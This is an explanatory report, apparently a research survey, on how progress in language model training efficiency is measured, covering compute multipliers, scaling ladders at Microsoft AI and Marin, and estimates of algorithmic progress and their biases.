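*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures progress by capability density, the number of parameters a reference model would need to match a model's performance divided by the number that model has. In the 2024 paper's fit to 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). This is about a 12-fold increase per year.

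Density measures ability per parameter, so overtraining raises it even though it wastes training compute. The billion-parameter model trained on 2,000 tokens per parameter matches a compute-optimal model with 4.2 billion parameters. Its density relative to compute-optimal models is therefore 4.2, which is about two doublings, or seven months of the trend, but its training compute multiplier is only 0.19.

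But overtraining can't sustain the trend for long. Under the refitted formula, even training this model on unlimited text would raise its density to only 6.8, equivalent to about nine months of progress. Distillation in the first row of the teacher table gives a density of about 1.6, equivalent to a little over two months. That figure probably understates distillation's contribution, because many small models also learn from teacher-written solutions after pretraining, which can improve test scores far more than it lowers the loss. Much of the remaining improvement presumably comes from better data and training methods, and some may come from tuning models to the tests.

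Small models have improved much less at remembering facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed model size, accuracy on factual questions rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which is indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law implies 1.29 points. A small model may learn a method of reasoning from a teacher's worked solutions, but it still needs parameters to store facts. The densing law therefore describes progress on certain kinds of tests and doesn't show that models can be smaller in general.

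Another measure is how long frontier abilities take to reach small models. Epoch AI estimates that models able to run on a single high-end gaming chip match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warns that small open models are more likely to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical use may be longer. For open models of any size, Epoch AI puts the average lag behind the best closed models in 2026 at four months.

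These delays don't show how quickly a small developer could reach the same abilities alone. If a small model learned from a frontier model's outputs, someone had to pay for the frontier run first, and the short delay partly measures how fast developers can copy. Distillation is unlikely to explain all of the fast progress, since Epoch AI notes that progress was still very fast in some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data.

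Separating the effects of distillation and overtraining would require matched runs of one small architecture, with and without a teacher, at several ratios of tokens to parameters. This comparison is rarely possible with released model families because their developers change the data and the training recipe at the same time. Busbridge and colleagues list several families, including Google's Gemma, whose developers got better models from distillation than from ordinary pretraining, but they also cite one study that found the opposite.

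## Scaling ladders and proxy runs: predicting what will pay off in a large run

Developers usually choose the methods for a frontier run by comparing them in proxy runs, small runs that stand in for the large one. A single proxy run gives the compute multiplier at one scale. A scaling ladder, a series of runs of increasing size under one fixed recipe, also shows whether the multiplier rises or falls with scale.

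### How a ladder works

The developer first writes a recipe that sets a model's full design from one number. *MAI-Thinking-1* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a ladder that uses the number of layers, L. The width is L × 256/3, the number of attention heads also follows from L, and all models in a comparison train on the same number of tokens per active parameter. A 12-layer model therefore has a width of 1,024 and 365 million active parameters, while a 78-layer model has a width of 6,656 and 35.6 billion active parameters. The recipe also needs rules for adjusting the learning rate and other hyperparameters to each model size.

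The developer then trains the current method at several sizes, called rungs, and fits a scaling law, L = A C^(−α) + E, to the losses. Each proposed change goes through the same rungs. If a changed model reaches a loss of L′ with compute C′, Microsoft AI calculates its "efficiency gain" as

[A / (L′ − E)]^(1/α) / C′

The numerator is the compute the current method would need to reach the same loss, so the ratio is the compute multiplier at the new method's budget. Repeating the calculation at each rung shows how the multiplier changes with scale.

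A careful developer fits only the lower rungs and checks whether the fit predicts the top one. If it does, the developer extrapolates the gap to the target size and decides whether to accept the change. At Microsoft, an accepted change becomes part of the baseline for the next ladder. Each new change must therefore save compute on top of the earlier ones, which avoids the overestimate from multiplying separately measured gains.

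### A change that loses on the lower rungs

Suppose the old method's loss is 1.8 + 1.2 × (C/10¹⁸)^(−0.150), and the new method's is 1.8 + 1.224 × (C/10¹⁸)^(−0.154). The new method's reducible loss is 2 percent higher at 10¹⁸ FLOP, but it falls slightly faster as compute increases. The ladder has four rungs, and the target is a run of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Old method's loss | New method's loss minus old | Multiplier (old method's budget) |
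|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 3.000 | +0.024 | 0.88 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.650 | +0.009 | 0.93 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.401 | +0.001 | 0.99 |
| 10²¹ | 2.226 | −0.003 | 1.05 |
| 10²⁴ (target) | 1.951 | −0.005 | 1.26 |

A developer who tested only at 10¹⁸ FLOP would reject a change that saves a fifth of the compute at the target scale. The ladder shows the trend, but the differences are small. The true crossover, where the change starts to save compute, is at 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

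Suppose the final loss varies randomly from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.002, and the developer trains each method once per rung. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 0.0028, nearly as large as the real gap on the top rung. The better method would have the higher loss there about one time in eight, by chance. A fit to all four rungs would put the crossover anywhere from about 4 × 10¹⁹ to 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP (a 95 percent range), and the multiplier at the target between 1.1 and 1.4. Without the top rung, the upper end of the crossover range rises to about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP.

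Training every model four times halves the noise and narrows the range for the crossover to 7 × 10¹⁹ to 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If the four rungs spanned one order of magnitude in compute instead of three, the error in the trend would be two to four times as large.

These ranges are optimistic because they assume perfect tuning and a known loss floor that both methods share. Lourie and colleagues found that estimates of the floor vary widely between samples of small runs. A developer who picks the method with the lowest extrapolated loss may therefore just be picking the one with the lowest floor estimate.

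An alternative is to fit the gap between the two curves directly, so that errors common to both cancel. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) does this for the gap between different kinds of test text, using models trained with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, and finds that more compute doesn't close every gap. The same approach could compare two training methods.

Lourie and colleagues also recommend some checks before trusting a ladder. The best losses from a random search should be distributed as theory predicts near an optimum. If they aren't, the search has probably missed the best settings. Larger models should be easier to tune than small ones, test scores should still follow the loss, and the fitted law should predict the result at a size left out of the fit. A method that passes only the last check may still be hard to scale up.

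### Microsoft's ladders

Microsoft AI used its ladder to design MAI-Base-1, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion active parameters out of about a trillion. One comparison used models with 12 to 30 layers. At 100 tokens per active parameter, training takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the smallest and about 4 × 10²¹ for the largest. The final run, on 30 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 1,500 times as much as the largest model in that comparison.

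The comparison tested whether to put experts in every layer or only in every second one. With one expert in each layer shared by all tokens, the every-layer design had a multiplier of 1.03 when measured in FLOP, but only 0.82 when measured in training time. Microsoft kept the alternating design. Most of its comparisons use FLOP, because established designs have had years of speed improvements that new designs haven't had yet.

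Most of the small architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, but the final run used about 860. Small runs also repeat data less unless the developer controls for it. The final run trained on the mathematics text 5.3 times on average, whereas a small run on the same collection would cover only part of it, once. Microsoft AI therefore shrank its data sources in ladder runs to imitate the final run's repetition.

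Microsoft made this a rule, called source scaling, in the ladder for its next model, MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. According to Xin, who built a miniature version of the ladder, every rung repeats each source the same number of times. Xin trained every model for one pass over its web text and four passes over its code. The smallest trained on 57 million tokens of code, or four passes over 14 million unique tokens, and the largest on about 450 million, or four passes over 113 million. If both had drawn on the full 122 million tokens of code, the small model would have trained on less than half of it once, while the large one would have gone through it nearly four times. Weight decay tuned on the small model would then have been too weak for a model that repeats its data.

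### A data mixture that won small and lost large

In an earlier generation of models, Microsoft AI compared two mixtures of training data. One was about half code, and the other had much more text on science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). In small runs, models trained on the STEM-heavy mixture were better at predicting unseen STEM text, as expected. After further checks at intermediate sizes, Microsoft trained a model with 23 billion active parameters on about 20 trillion tokens of each mixture. By the 6ND rule, each run took about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

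The STEM-heavy model was ahead at first, but the code-heavy one overtook it about halfway through training and finished with a lower loss on the same STEM text. The researchers traced this to two sources of good STEM text that contained many near-duplicates and little variety. These sources made up 11.8 percent of the STEM-heavy mixture and 0.3 percent of the code-heavy one. The researchers suspect that these sources helped small models but were less useful to a large one.

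Source scaling might not have caught this problem. Suppose every page in a source has 20 near-copies. A random 1 percent sample contains an average of 0.2 copies of a given page, so a small model trains on most of its pages once, while the large one trains on each about 20 times. This difference remains even if both models make the same number of passes over their data. Removing near-duplicates first or sampling whole clusters of similar pages would help.

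For MAI-Base-1, Microsoft limited each dataset to eight repetitions and retrained its best candidate mixtures with 2.8 times the compute of the earlier search. In that test, the best mixture no longer changed with scale. This is encouraging, but a 2.8-fold increase is small compared with the increase in compute needed to reach the final run.

### Public forecasts

In 2023, OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Outsiders could not verify this. Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, now publishes its predictions before its large runs finish.

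The largest of Marin's Delphi models, a dense transformer with 25 billion parameters, took about 10²³ FLOP to train. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* reports that a forecast made with 300 times less compute than that run came within 0.2 percent of the model's final loss. Marin then moved to mixture-of-experts models. Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that one with 129 billion parameters came within 1 percent of its forecast.

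On the compute-optimal curve with Besiroglu and colleagues' refitted constants, a 1 percent difference in loss at 10²³ FLOP corresponds to a factor of about 1.7 in compute, and a 0.2 percent difference to about 11 percent of compute. These forecasts are good evidence that nothing went badly wrong as the recipe was scaled up, but they couldn't confirm that one change in the recipe had a multiplier of 1.2, which would take a second run without the change.

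Marin's largest model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. Its scaling ladder had four rungs, from 1.6 billion to 27.7 billion parameters, and used about 1 percent of the final run's compute, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a public forecast of the model's score on Paloma, a test of how well a model predicts text from many sources. About two weeks into the run, Hall wrote that it was following the predictions. The model finished training on 18 trillion tokens on November 5.

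*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) describes several faults that the ladder exposed and ordinary small runs would have hidden. Without the z-loss, which stops the output scores from drifting, the loss diverged only in heavily overtrained models. Another fault involved the optimizer for the embedding table. In a run of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, the largest spike in the table's gradient was about 6 times the median. Raising the table's learning rate by 20 percent increased the spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40 percent increased it to about 700 times. A small run with a slightly too high learning rate therefore exposed a weakness that might otherwise have appeared only in the large run.

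Marin considered more than the compute multiplier when choosing its design. The team had 768 chips and a December deadline, so the speed it could get from the hardware mattered more than how much the model learned per operation. The 129-billion-parameter model had a theoretical speed-up of 6.7 over the dense recipe, but Hall puts the realised speed-up at 3.6 on the chips used. Dial adds that two earlier runs had finished with no loss spikes. That evidence of stability wouldn't have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger advantage to be worth the risk.

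### How often small runs choose correctly

DataDecide, a 2025 project led by the non-profit research institute Ai2, tested this by training models of several sizes on 25 text collections. It checked whether the collections ranked in the same order for small models as for models with a billion parameters. Comparing models with 150 million parameters correctly identified the better of two collections about 80 percent of the time. None of the eight scaling-law methods tested was more accurate for the same compute.

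This result is weak evidence against ladders, because the target was only about seven times larger than the small models. Few rankings reverse over so small a gap in size, so the main source of error is noise, and one larger run is less noisy than an extrapolation from several smaller ones. A ladder is more useful when the target needs hundreds or thousands of times more compute than the largest test, because an 80 percent success rate at one-seventh of the size is weak evidence that single runs can predict rankings across so large a gap.

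*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) found that slight changes to the hyperparameters of small runs can reverse the ranking of two datasets, because the best values differ between datasets. It recommends training all the small models at a much lower learning rate than usual, which gave rankings closer to those of larger, well-tuned models.

Choosing a mixture is harder than choosing between two datasets because there are so many possible mixtures. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin divided its text into 200 groups by topic and quality. The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the weight of each group. That is only about five runs per weight, so this approach relies on the assumption that the groups combine in a fairly simple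 way. It also relies on the assumption that a mixture that suits small models will suit the large one, which Microsoft's experience shows can be false.

### Picking the best of many noisy results

A developer who tests many changes and keeps the best one will overestimate its benefit. Suppose 50 changes have no effect, and random variation in loss has a standard deviation of 0.002. The change with the best result will still seem to lower the loss by about 0.0045. At 10²⁰ FLOP in the example above, this looks like a multiplier of 1.05. With 1,000 such changes, the apparent multiplier is 1.07.

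Picking the apparent winner also overstates the gain when the changes have real effects. If the true effects of 50 changes vary with a standard deviation of 0.001, half that of the noise, the apparent winner will lower the measured loss by about 0.0050 on average, but only 0.0010 of that will be real. The developer can get an unbiased estimate by retraining the top few candidates with new random seeds and using only the new runs.

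This correction matters more when automated agents do the research, because an agent can try thousands of changes on a small model and keep every one that lowers the loss. Some of the gains will be luck, and others will be real but specific to that model size, such as those from a batch size or learning rate that suits a very short run. Gains from better settings should also tend to shrink as models grow and become easier to tune.

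Improvements found on one small model are only candidates until they are tested on larger ones. A convincing test would freeze the agent's changes, use them to train models with new seeds on several higher rungs, and compare the results with a baseline that had received the same amount of tuning. Testing the changes together would show whether the total gain survives. Removing them one at a time at the larger size would help show which ones were responsible.

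### Benchmark scores that don't follow the loss

Developers care about what a model can do, but many of the test scores that measure this are much harder to predict than loss. Lourie and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which as few as 39 percent of tasks scaled reliably. On some tasks, scores stay flat and then jump, and on others larger models do worse.

The scoring rule can cause such a jump. Suppose a model has to produce 20 tokens in a row, gets each right with the same probability, and scores only if all 20 are correct. With a per-token accuracy of 80 percent, it succeeds about 1 percent of the time. This rises to about 12 percent at 90 percent accuracy and 36 percent at 95 percent accuracy. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but a developer with only small models would see scores near zero and learn almost nothing about which method is better.

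A test's format can also distort its results. Microsoft AI notes that multiple-choice tests measure a model's ability to handle the format as well as its ability to answer the question, and that the ability to handle the format may appear only in surprisingly large models. One mathematics test requires answers in a special box command, and one programming test mixes two kinds of line ending. A training dataset that happens to use the right format can then seem to teach mathematics or programming, even if it only teaches the format.

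Microsoft measures the loss on correct answers and other high-quality text. The model predicts each token given the correct text so far, so an early mistake doesn't affect later predictions, and partial progress lowers the loss. The company uses nearly 40 such tests, mostly private, and combines them with fixed weights, giving half the total weight to code. DataDecide also found that measures based on the probability of the correct answer made small experiments more reliable.

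The measured savings still depend on the text used for testing. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) reports a ladder with rungs from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP and compares the company's recipe with other developers' models by their loss on unseen text. The claimed efficiency multiplier over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra is 47 on private code, 35 on research papers and 15 on mathematics. The corresponding figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro are 48, 45 and 127. These figures compare whole recipes, including data, so a recipe with more mathematics in its training text could do especially well on the mathematics test without being more efficient in general.

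Developers can forecast a model's test score in two steps. They first predict its loss on the correct answers from its size and number of training tokens, then convert that loss into accuracy. Ai2 used this method with a ladder that took about 1 percent of the compute of its two target models, which had 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions were within 2 percentage points for both models. On four others, the average error was 6.9 points, often because those scores were noisy. According to FriendliAI, Marin uses a two-step regression for tests of general knowledge, programming and school mathematics.

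An error of 2 points may be good enough for planning, but many useful changes would move a score by less than that. Comparing losses is usually a better way to choose between methods, with the test scores used as a check.

More detailed measurements may improve these forecasts. An average loss hides which tokens become easier to predict and which don't change. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast test accuracy from a model's earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens, and finds that this works better than using the average loss.

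Loss is also a more reliable guide for comparing architectures and optimizers than for comparing training data. Lourie and colleagues argue that two models trained on the same data with equal loss have equal abilities, even if their architectures differ. Their argument doesn't apply when the training data changes, and they say that small experiments on data probably need different techniques.

### Changes that an affordable ladder would miss

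A gain that grows smoothly is partly visible on the lower rungs, even if the new method is still losing there. The developer should measure the gap as a share of the reducible loss, because the absolute gap between any two methods with similar curves shrinks as both approach the irreducible loss. In the example above, the new method's disadvantage falls from 2 percent of the reducible loss at 10¹⁸ FLOP to 0.1 percent at 10²⁰. With enough repeated runs, a developer could see that trend and keep the change to test on a higher rung.

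Changes that start to matter only past some threshold, such as a certain batch size, are harder to detect. Microsoft's final run processed 134 million tokens per step. Its smallest ladder model, at 100 tokens per active parameter, trains on about 37 billion tokens, which would be only about 270 steps at that batch size. Small rungs therefore have to use smaller batches, so they would never reveal the advantage of an optimizer that is better only with very large batches.

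Long context is another example. Marin trained its 535-billion-parameter model mostly on sequences of about 4,000 tokens, then extended them to 16,000 and later 65,000. A new form of attention that helps only with long documents would show no benefit in the first stage. A developer can test it separately by extending a few small models to long sequences, but those models may be too weak to use the extra context.

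Some effects of pretraining choices appear only after pretraining. Microsoft AI lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak by the end of the run, instead of the more common hundredth, because the smaller reduction gave better results after reinforcement learning. A ladder scored on pretraining loss alone could easily have favoured the wrong setting. A proper test would put each candidate through reinforcement learning, but small models may not solve enough hard problems to learn from that training.

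Implementation details can also change the result. In many mixture-of-experts systems, each expert has a limit on how many tokens it can process and drops the excess. Microsoft AI found that the best way to balance tokens between experts could depend on whether this limit existed, even when experts dropped few tokens, and switched to a system that never drops any. A method that does best in a ladder run on one chip, where balancing is easy, might work badly across thousands of chips.

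How much a developer can learn from a scaling ladder depends on its compute budget. For a frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP, training an old and a new method at 10²⁴ FLOP each would take 2 percent of the final compute. Each test run would use more than a third of the compute used to train Marin's largest model. A large laboratory can run a few comparisons of that size for its most important decisions, but not for every idea, so most ideas have to show some promise in much smaller runs first. An idea that looks worthless below 10²³ FLOP will probably get a large test only if someone has a theoretical reason to believe in it.

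## What a single quoted multiplier means

People often sum up years of progress in training methods in one number. In a widely quoted example, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, equivalent to cutting the compute needed about threefold every year. The estimate assumes that a better method reduces compute by the same factor at every training scale, but the largest gains seem to depend on scale.

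### A trend fitted to published models

Ho and colleagues did not train old and new models side by side. They collected about 231 published language models with their sizes, amounts of training text, publication dates and losses on standard texts such as Wikipedia articles. They then fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more effective every year:

L = A / (N e^(gY))^α + B / (D e^(hY))^β

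Y is the publication date, in years after a reference year, and g and h are the growth rates of parameter efficiency and data efficiency. Compute is proportional to N times D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) each year. In the preferred fit, the required compute halves every 8.4 months, so g + h is about 0.99. The formula applies the same two rates to models of every size, so it assumes that the gains don't depend on scale.

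The uncertainty in the halving time is wide, and compounding makes it much wider. The 95 percent interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and over nine years those two values give total gains of 17 million-fold and 190-fold. The central value of 8.4 months gives about 7,400-fold, while a 22,000-fold gain requires a halving time of 7.5 months. With updated data, Epoch AI estimates a 3-fold gain per year, with an interval from 1.5 to 64.

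Ho and colleagues also point out that they never observed a 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one, in their data. They had little reason to expect one, because early researchers did not train their models with very large amounts of compute. The 22,000 figure is therefore extrapolated from a trend, and nobody has measured it directly.

### Where the gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues tried to rebuild the total savings from individual algorithmic changes. They could account for a factor of about 3,360 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their compute budget for 2023.

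| Change | Multiplier | Doublings | Share on a log scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer of roughly the 2017 design | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Mixture of experts and smaller refinements | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
| All changes | 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

(The 352 is close to the 365 from the LSTM scaling fits only by coincidence. The 365 compares LSTMs with a modern transformer and uses the LSTM's budget.)

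Each share in the last column is the logarithm of that change's multiplier divided by the logarithm of the total multiplier, which is the same as the change's share of the doublings. Logarithms are used because the changes combine by multiplication, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. By this measure, the two scale-dependent changes together account for 88 percent of the total, but without the other changes they would give a multiplier of about 1,300, which is 39 percent of 3,360.

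The compute savings over the same period are much smaller for small models. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP, the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested account for a factor of 7.9. Adding estimates from the literature for changes they didn't test raises this to about 76.

Ho and colleagues had estimated the transformer's contribution by assuming that it lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale. They found a reduction of 4.6 percent, which is equivalent to a 7.2-fold compute saving (interval 3.3 to 46), or about 20 percent of all progress on a log scale. If the transformer's real advantage grows with compute, their formula can't attribute that growth to the transformer, and much of it was probably counted in the yearly trend instead.

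That leaves a factor of about 6.5 between 3,360 and 22,000. Better data could explain some of it, because the regression can't separate better data from better use of data, and the reconstruction leaves data out. In the experiment on public text collections, six years of better data gave a factor of 12 at 10¹⁹ FLOP. But that experiment used test scores, and the gain in loss on Wikipedia text could be much smaller.

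Tokenizers are another candidate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a finding that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68 percent. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, argues that this figure comes from an unrealistic comparison, in which a tokenizer built only from English text has to handle many languages. The essay suggests that methods for handling long texts, which the reconstruction also omits, may matter more.

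The gap may also be due only to error in the two estimates. Changing the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25 percent moves the reconstructed total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, a range that includes 22,000. An earlier version of the same study had a total of 6,930, and therefore a gap of only a factor of 3.2. The two methods roughly agree, but with ranges this wide, their agreement is weak evidence that either total is right.

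### Progress compared with what?

A gain that grows with scale can look like new algorithmic progress in years when nobody invents anything. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose that transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 levels of compute and 10N times as efficient at 2025 levels. Developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then only make them bigger. A regression like the one above would show a further tenfold improvement in algorithms between 2018 and 2025.

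Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of MoE models that differ only in compute. The series improves by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but by 0 percent when measured against a dense transformer.

The table starts from 10²¹ FLOP, and the compute of the MoE models grows by a factor of 4.2 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues use for frontier models. They set the MoE gain at a constant 2, so a dense transformer needs twice as much compute to match each MoE model. The fitted LSTM and transformer curves then give the compute an LSTM would need to reach the same loss.

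| Year | MoE model (FLOP) | Dense transformer with the same loss (FLOP) | LSTM with the same loss (FLOP) | Multiplier over the dense transformer | Multiplier over the LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²¹ | 2.0 × 10²¹ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | 2 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 8.4 × 10²¹ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 2 | 6,100 |
| 2 | 1.8 × 10²² | 3.5 × 10²² | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 2 | 10,600 |
| 3 | 7.4 × 10²² | 1.5 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 2 | 18,500 |

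The LSTM needs 7.3 times as much compute each year, while the MoE model uses 4.2 times as much. The multiplier over the LSTM therefore grows by a factor of 7.3/4.2, or about 75 percent a year. If the LSTM's compute grows by a factor of 4.2 a year instead, the same curves give 49 percent. The published figure of 63 percent lies between the two.

The 0 percent figure assumes that the MoE gain is constant. In Ant Group's fitted law, the gain grows by 16 to 33 percent with every tenfold increase in compute. With compute growing 4.2-fold a year, the gain grows by 10 to 19 percent a year. The figure is certain to be exactly zero only if the reference model uses the same recipe as the series.

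Holding compute fixed removes the apparent progress that comes from scaling alone. Using figures from the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, Forethought compares efficiency gains between 2017 and 2025 and reports a 21,400-fold gain if compute grows over the period, but a 155-fold gain if it stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain comes from one change, the switch to transformers.

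### Labs choose their compute

Estimates from published models have another problem, which would remain even if every gain were scale-invariant. Ho and colleagues assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows what happens if they don't. In a simplified version with data as the only limit on performance, the loss is

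ln L = ln B − β (ln D + rY + ε)

Here r is the true yearly rate of progress, and ε is how far a laboratory's algorithms are ahead of or behind the average for that year. The regression leaves out ε, which would be harmless if ε were unrelated to the amount of data, D, but laboratories decide how far to scale after seeing how well their methods work.

If laboratories with better algorithms also use more data, the regression attributes the whole improvement to the data, so it overestimates β and underestimates r. The regression can also overestimate r, because a company with much better algorithms might beat its competitors with a modest dataset and see no reason to collect more.

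Whitfill simulated both cases, using the dates and dataset sizes from the study by Ho and colleagues and a true rate of 45 percent a year. The regression gave 16.5 percent when the correlation between ε and ln D was 0.5, and 93 percent when it was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate of progress is too high. Ho and colleagues estimated β at about 0.04, but controlled experiments give about 0.37. Since the rate is the yearly improvement divided by β, Whitfill suggests as a first pass that the published rate might be overstated by a factor of nine.

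A correction that large is hard to believe. A ninefold lower rate would reduce the total gain over nine years from 22,000 to about 3, which is less than the factor of 7.9 between LSTMs and modern transformers in tiny models. The two values of β also come from different formulas. Ho and colleagues left the loss floor out of most of their fits because they couldn't estimate it from their data. Omitting the floor lowers the fitted β, but it should lower the yearly improvement by about the same proportion, so the ratio of the two should be nearly unchanged. They report that including a floor made little difference to the halving time. Whitfill also warns that the two values of β could differ for many reasons other than selection.

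The direction and size of the bias therefore remain unknown. Whitfill recommends experiments in which researchers assign the algorithm or the amount of compute themselves. The LSTM and transformer runs are a very small experiment of this kind.

### A higher line or a steeper one

Test scores raise the same question about scale as losses do. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score and models it as

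capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Progress that raises b lifts the whole line, so the compute multiplier is e^(Δb/k) at every scale. If k rises instead, the line gets steeper and the multiplier grows with compute. Even a 5 percent rise in k makes the multiplier at 10²⁵ FLOP about 1.6 times the multiplier at 10²¹.

The main estimate assumes that only b changes. The researchers measured k within three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

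The result is very sensitive to the slope k. The three families have slopes of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which give yearly factors of about 5, 4 and 20. Including the uncertainty in b widens the range to 1 to 50. Other ways of estimating the slope from the same scores give central estimates of 2.7 and 20 for the yearly factor. The three slopes also fit poorly with the assumption that k is constant, although the researchers distrust the value of 0.12 and couldn't explain it.

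An appendix describes how to test for a changing slope by comparing how fast capability rises at several fixed levels of compute. If k were increasing, capability would rise faster at higher levels. The researchers' rough estimates of these rates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 capability units a year with no clear pattern, but each used at most ten models. They concluded that they had too little data to test whether progress depends on scale.

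Small samples can also produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold improvement repeated every month, it would compound to a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, per year.

### When one number is enough

A single multiplier applies at any scale if the gain is scale-invariant, and otherwise it usually works well over a narrow range of compute. Suppose a developer measures a gain at a third of the compute of the planned run. If it grows as slowly as the combined gain from the small transformer refinements, it will be about 5 percent larger in the final run. A typical MoE gain will be about 12 percent larger, and the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would be 36 percent larger. At very large budgets, the saving from replacing the Kaplan rule would be about 75 percent larger, so for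 that change even a threefold increase in compute matters.

A single yearly rate can also be a fair summary of the frontier's history. When compute grows by a steady factor each year, a gain that rises as a power of compute also rises exponentially with time. In data from frontier models alone, such a gain looks the same as a steady stream of inventions. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents change over time, but these formulas predicted the performance of models left out of the fit only about as well as their preferred one did, so they had little evidence for preferring a more complicated description.

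A rate that describes progress at the frontier does not apply to a developer whose compute stayed the same, and it doesn't measure how much of that progress came from new ideas. Ho and colleagues warn that their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make extremely small models match much larger ones.

### What to report with a multiplier

Anyone who quotes a multiplier should name the reference method, since the MoE series above improves quickly or not at all depending on the reference. They should also give the compute level and say which method it applies to. For example, the fitted LSTM and transformer curves give a multiplier of either 365 or 3,600, depending on which method uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

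A multiplier also depends on the measures of performance and cost. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, a factor of roughly 600. As a rough guess, the essay attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to code that uses the chips more fully and 8 to better data. Only the algorithms and data reduce the number of operations, so the compute multiplier would be about 40. The factor for data might be much smaller if the measure of performance were loss instead of test scores.

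Mixing these measures can lead to double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity it can use drops from 60 to 40 percent because the chips spend longer waiting for each other. Its engineers then bring the share back to 60 percent. The company could call this a multiplier of 1.5, but a forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60 percent and also applies the multiplier would count the same gain twice.

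A report should also describe how thoroughly the researchers tuned each method, because better tuning cut the apparent multiplier for scaled weight decay from 1.52 to 1.03. Finally, it should give the range of compute the researchers tested, so readers can tell a measurement from an extrapolation.

For the LSTM result, a complete statement might be: "A modern transformer needs about 365 times less compute to match the loss of a one-layer LSTM trained with 1.3 × 10²² FLOP on web text in sequences of 128 tokens. We tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture in short runs at 11 widths and took most other settings from earlier work. We fitted the LSTM curve to runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ FLOP and extrapolated from there."

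## Consequences for forecasts and for limits on training compute

Forecasters often project a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms into the future, and policy researchers use the same figure to judge how large a training run an international agreement could safely allow. Both uses assume that the gain would continue if training compute stopped growing. If much of the gain came from running existing methods at larger scale, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

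### If training compute stops growing

Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on compute, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, because the largest past gains grew with compute. A developer whose compute budget stopped growing would keep the multiplier it had reached but would need new ideas to raise it further.

The 155-fold gain at a fixed 10¹⁸ FLOP gives a rough idea of the slowdown. It is 7.3 doublings, about half of the 14.4 doublings in the 21,400-fold gain with growing compute. The yearly rate depends on the period over which the 155-fold gain is spread. James Tillman, who wrote the Forethought analysis of scale-dependent algorithms, spreads it over 2017 to 2025 and gets about 1.9x a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a post by a member of the team behind the 155-fold figure, spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets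 1.58x. The longer period is probably right, because it is the one the study covers.

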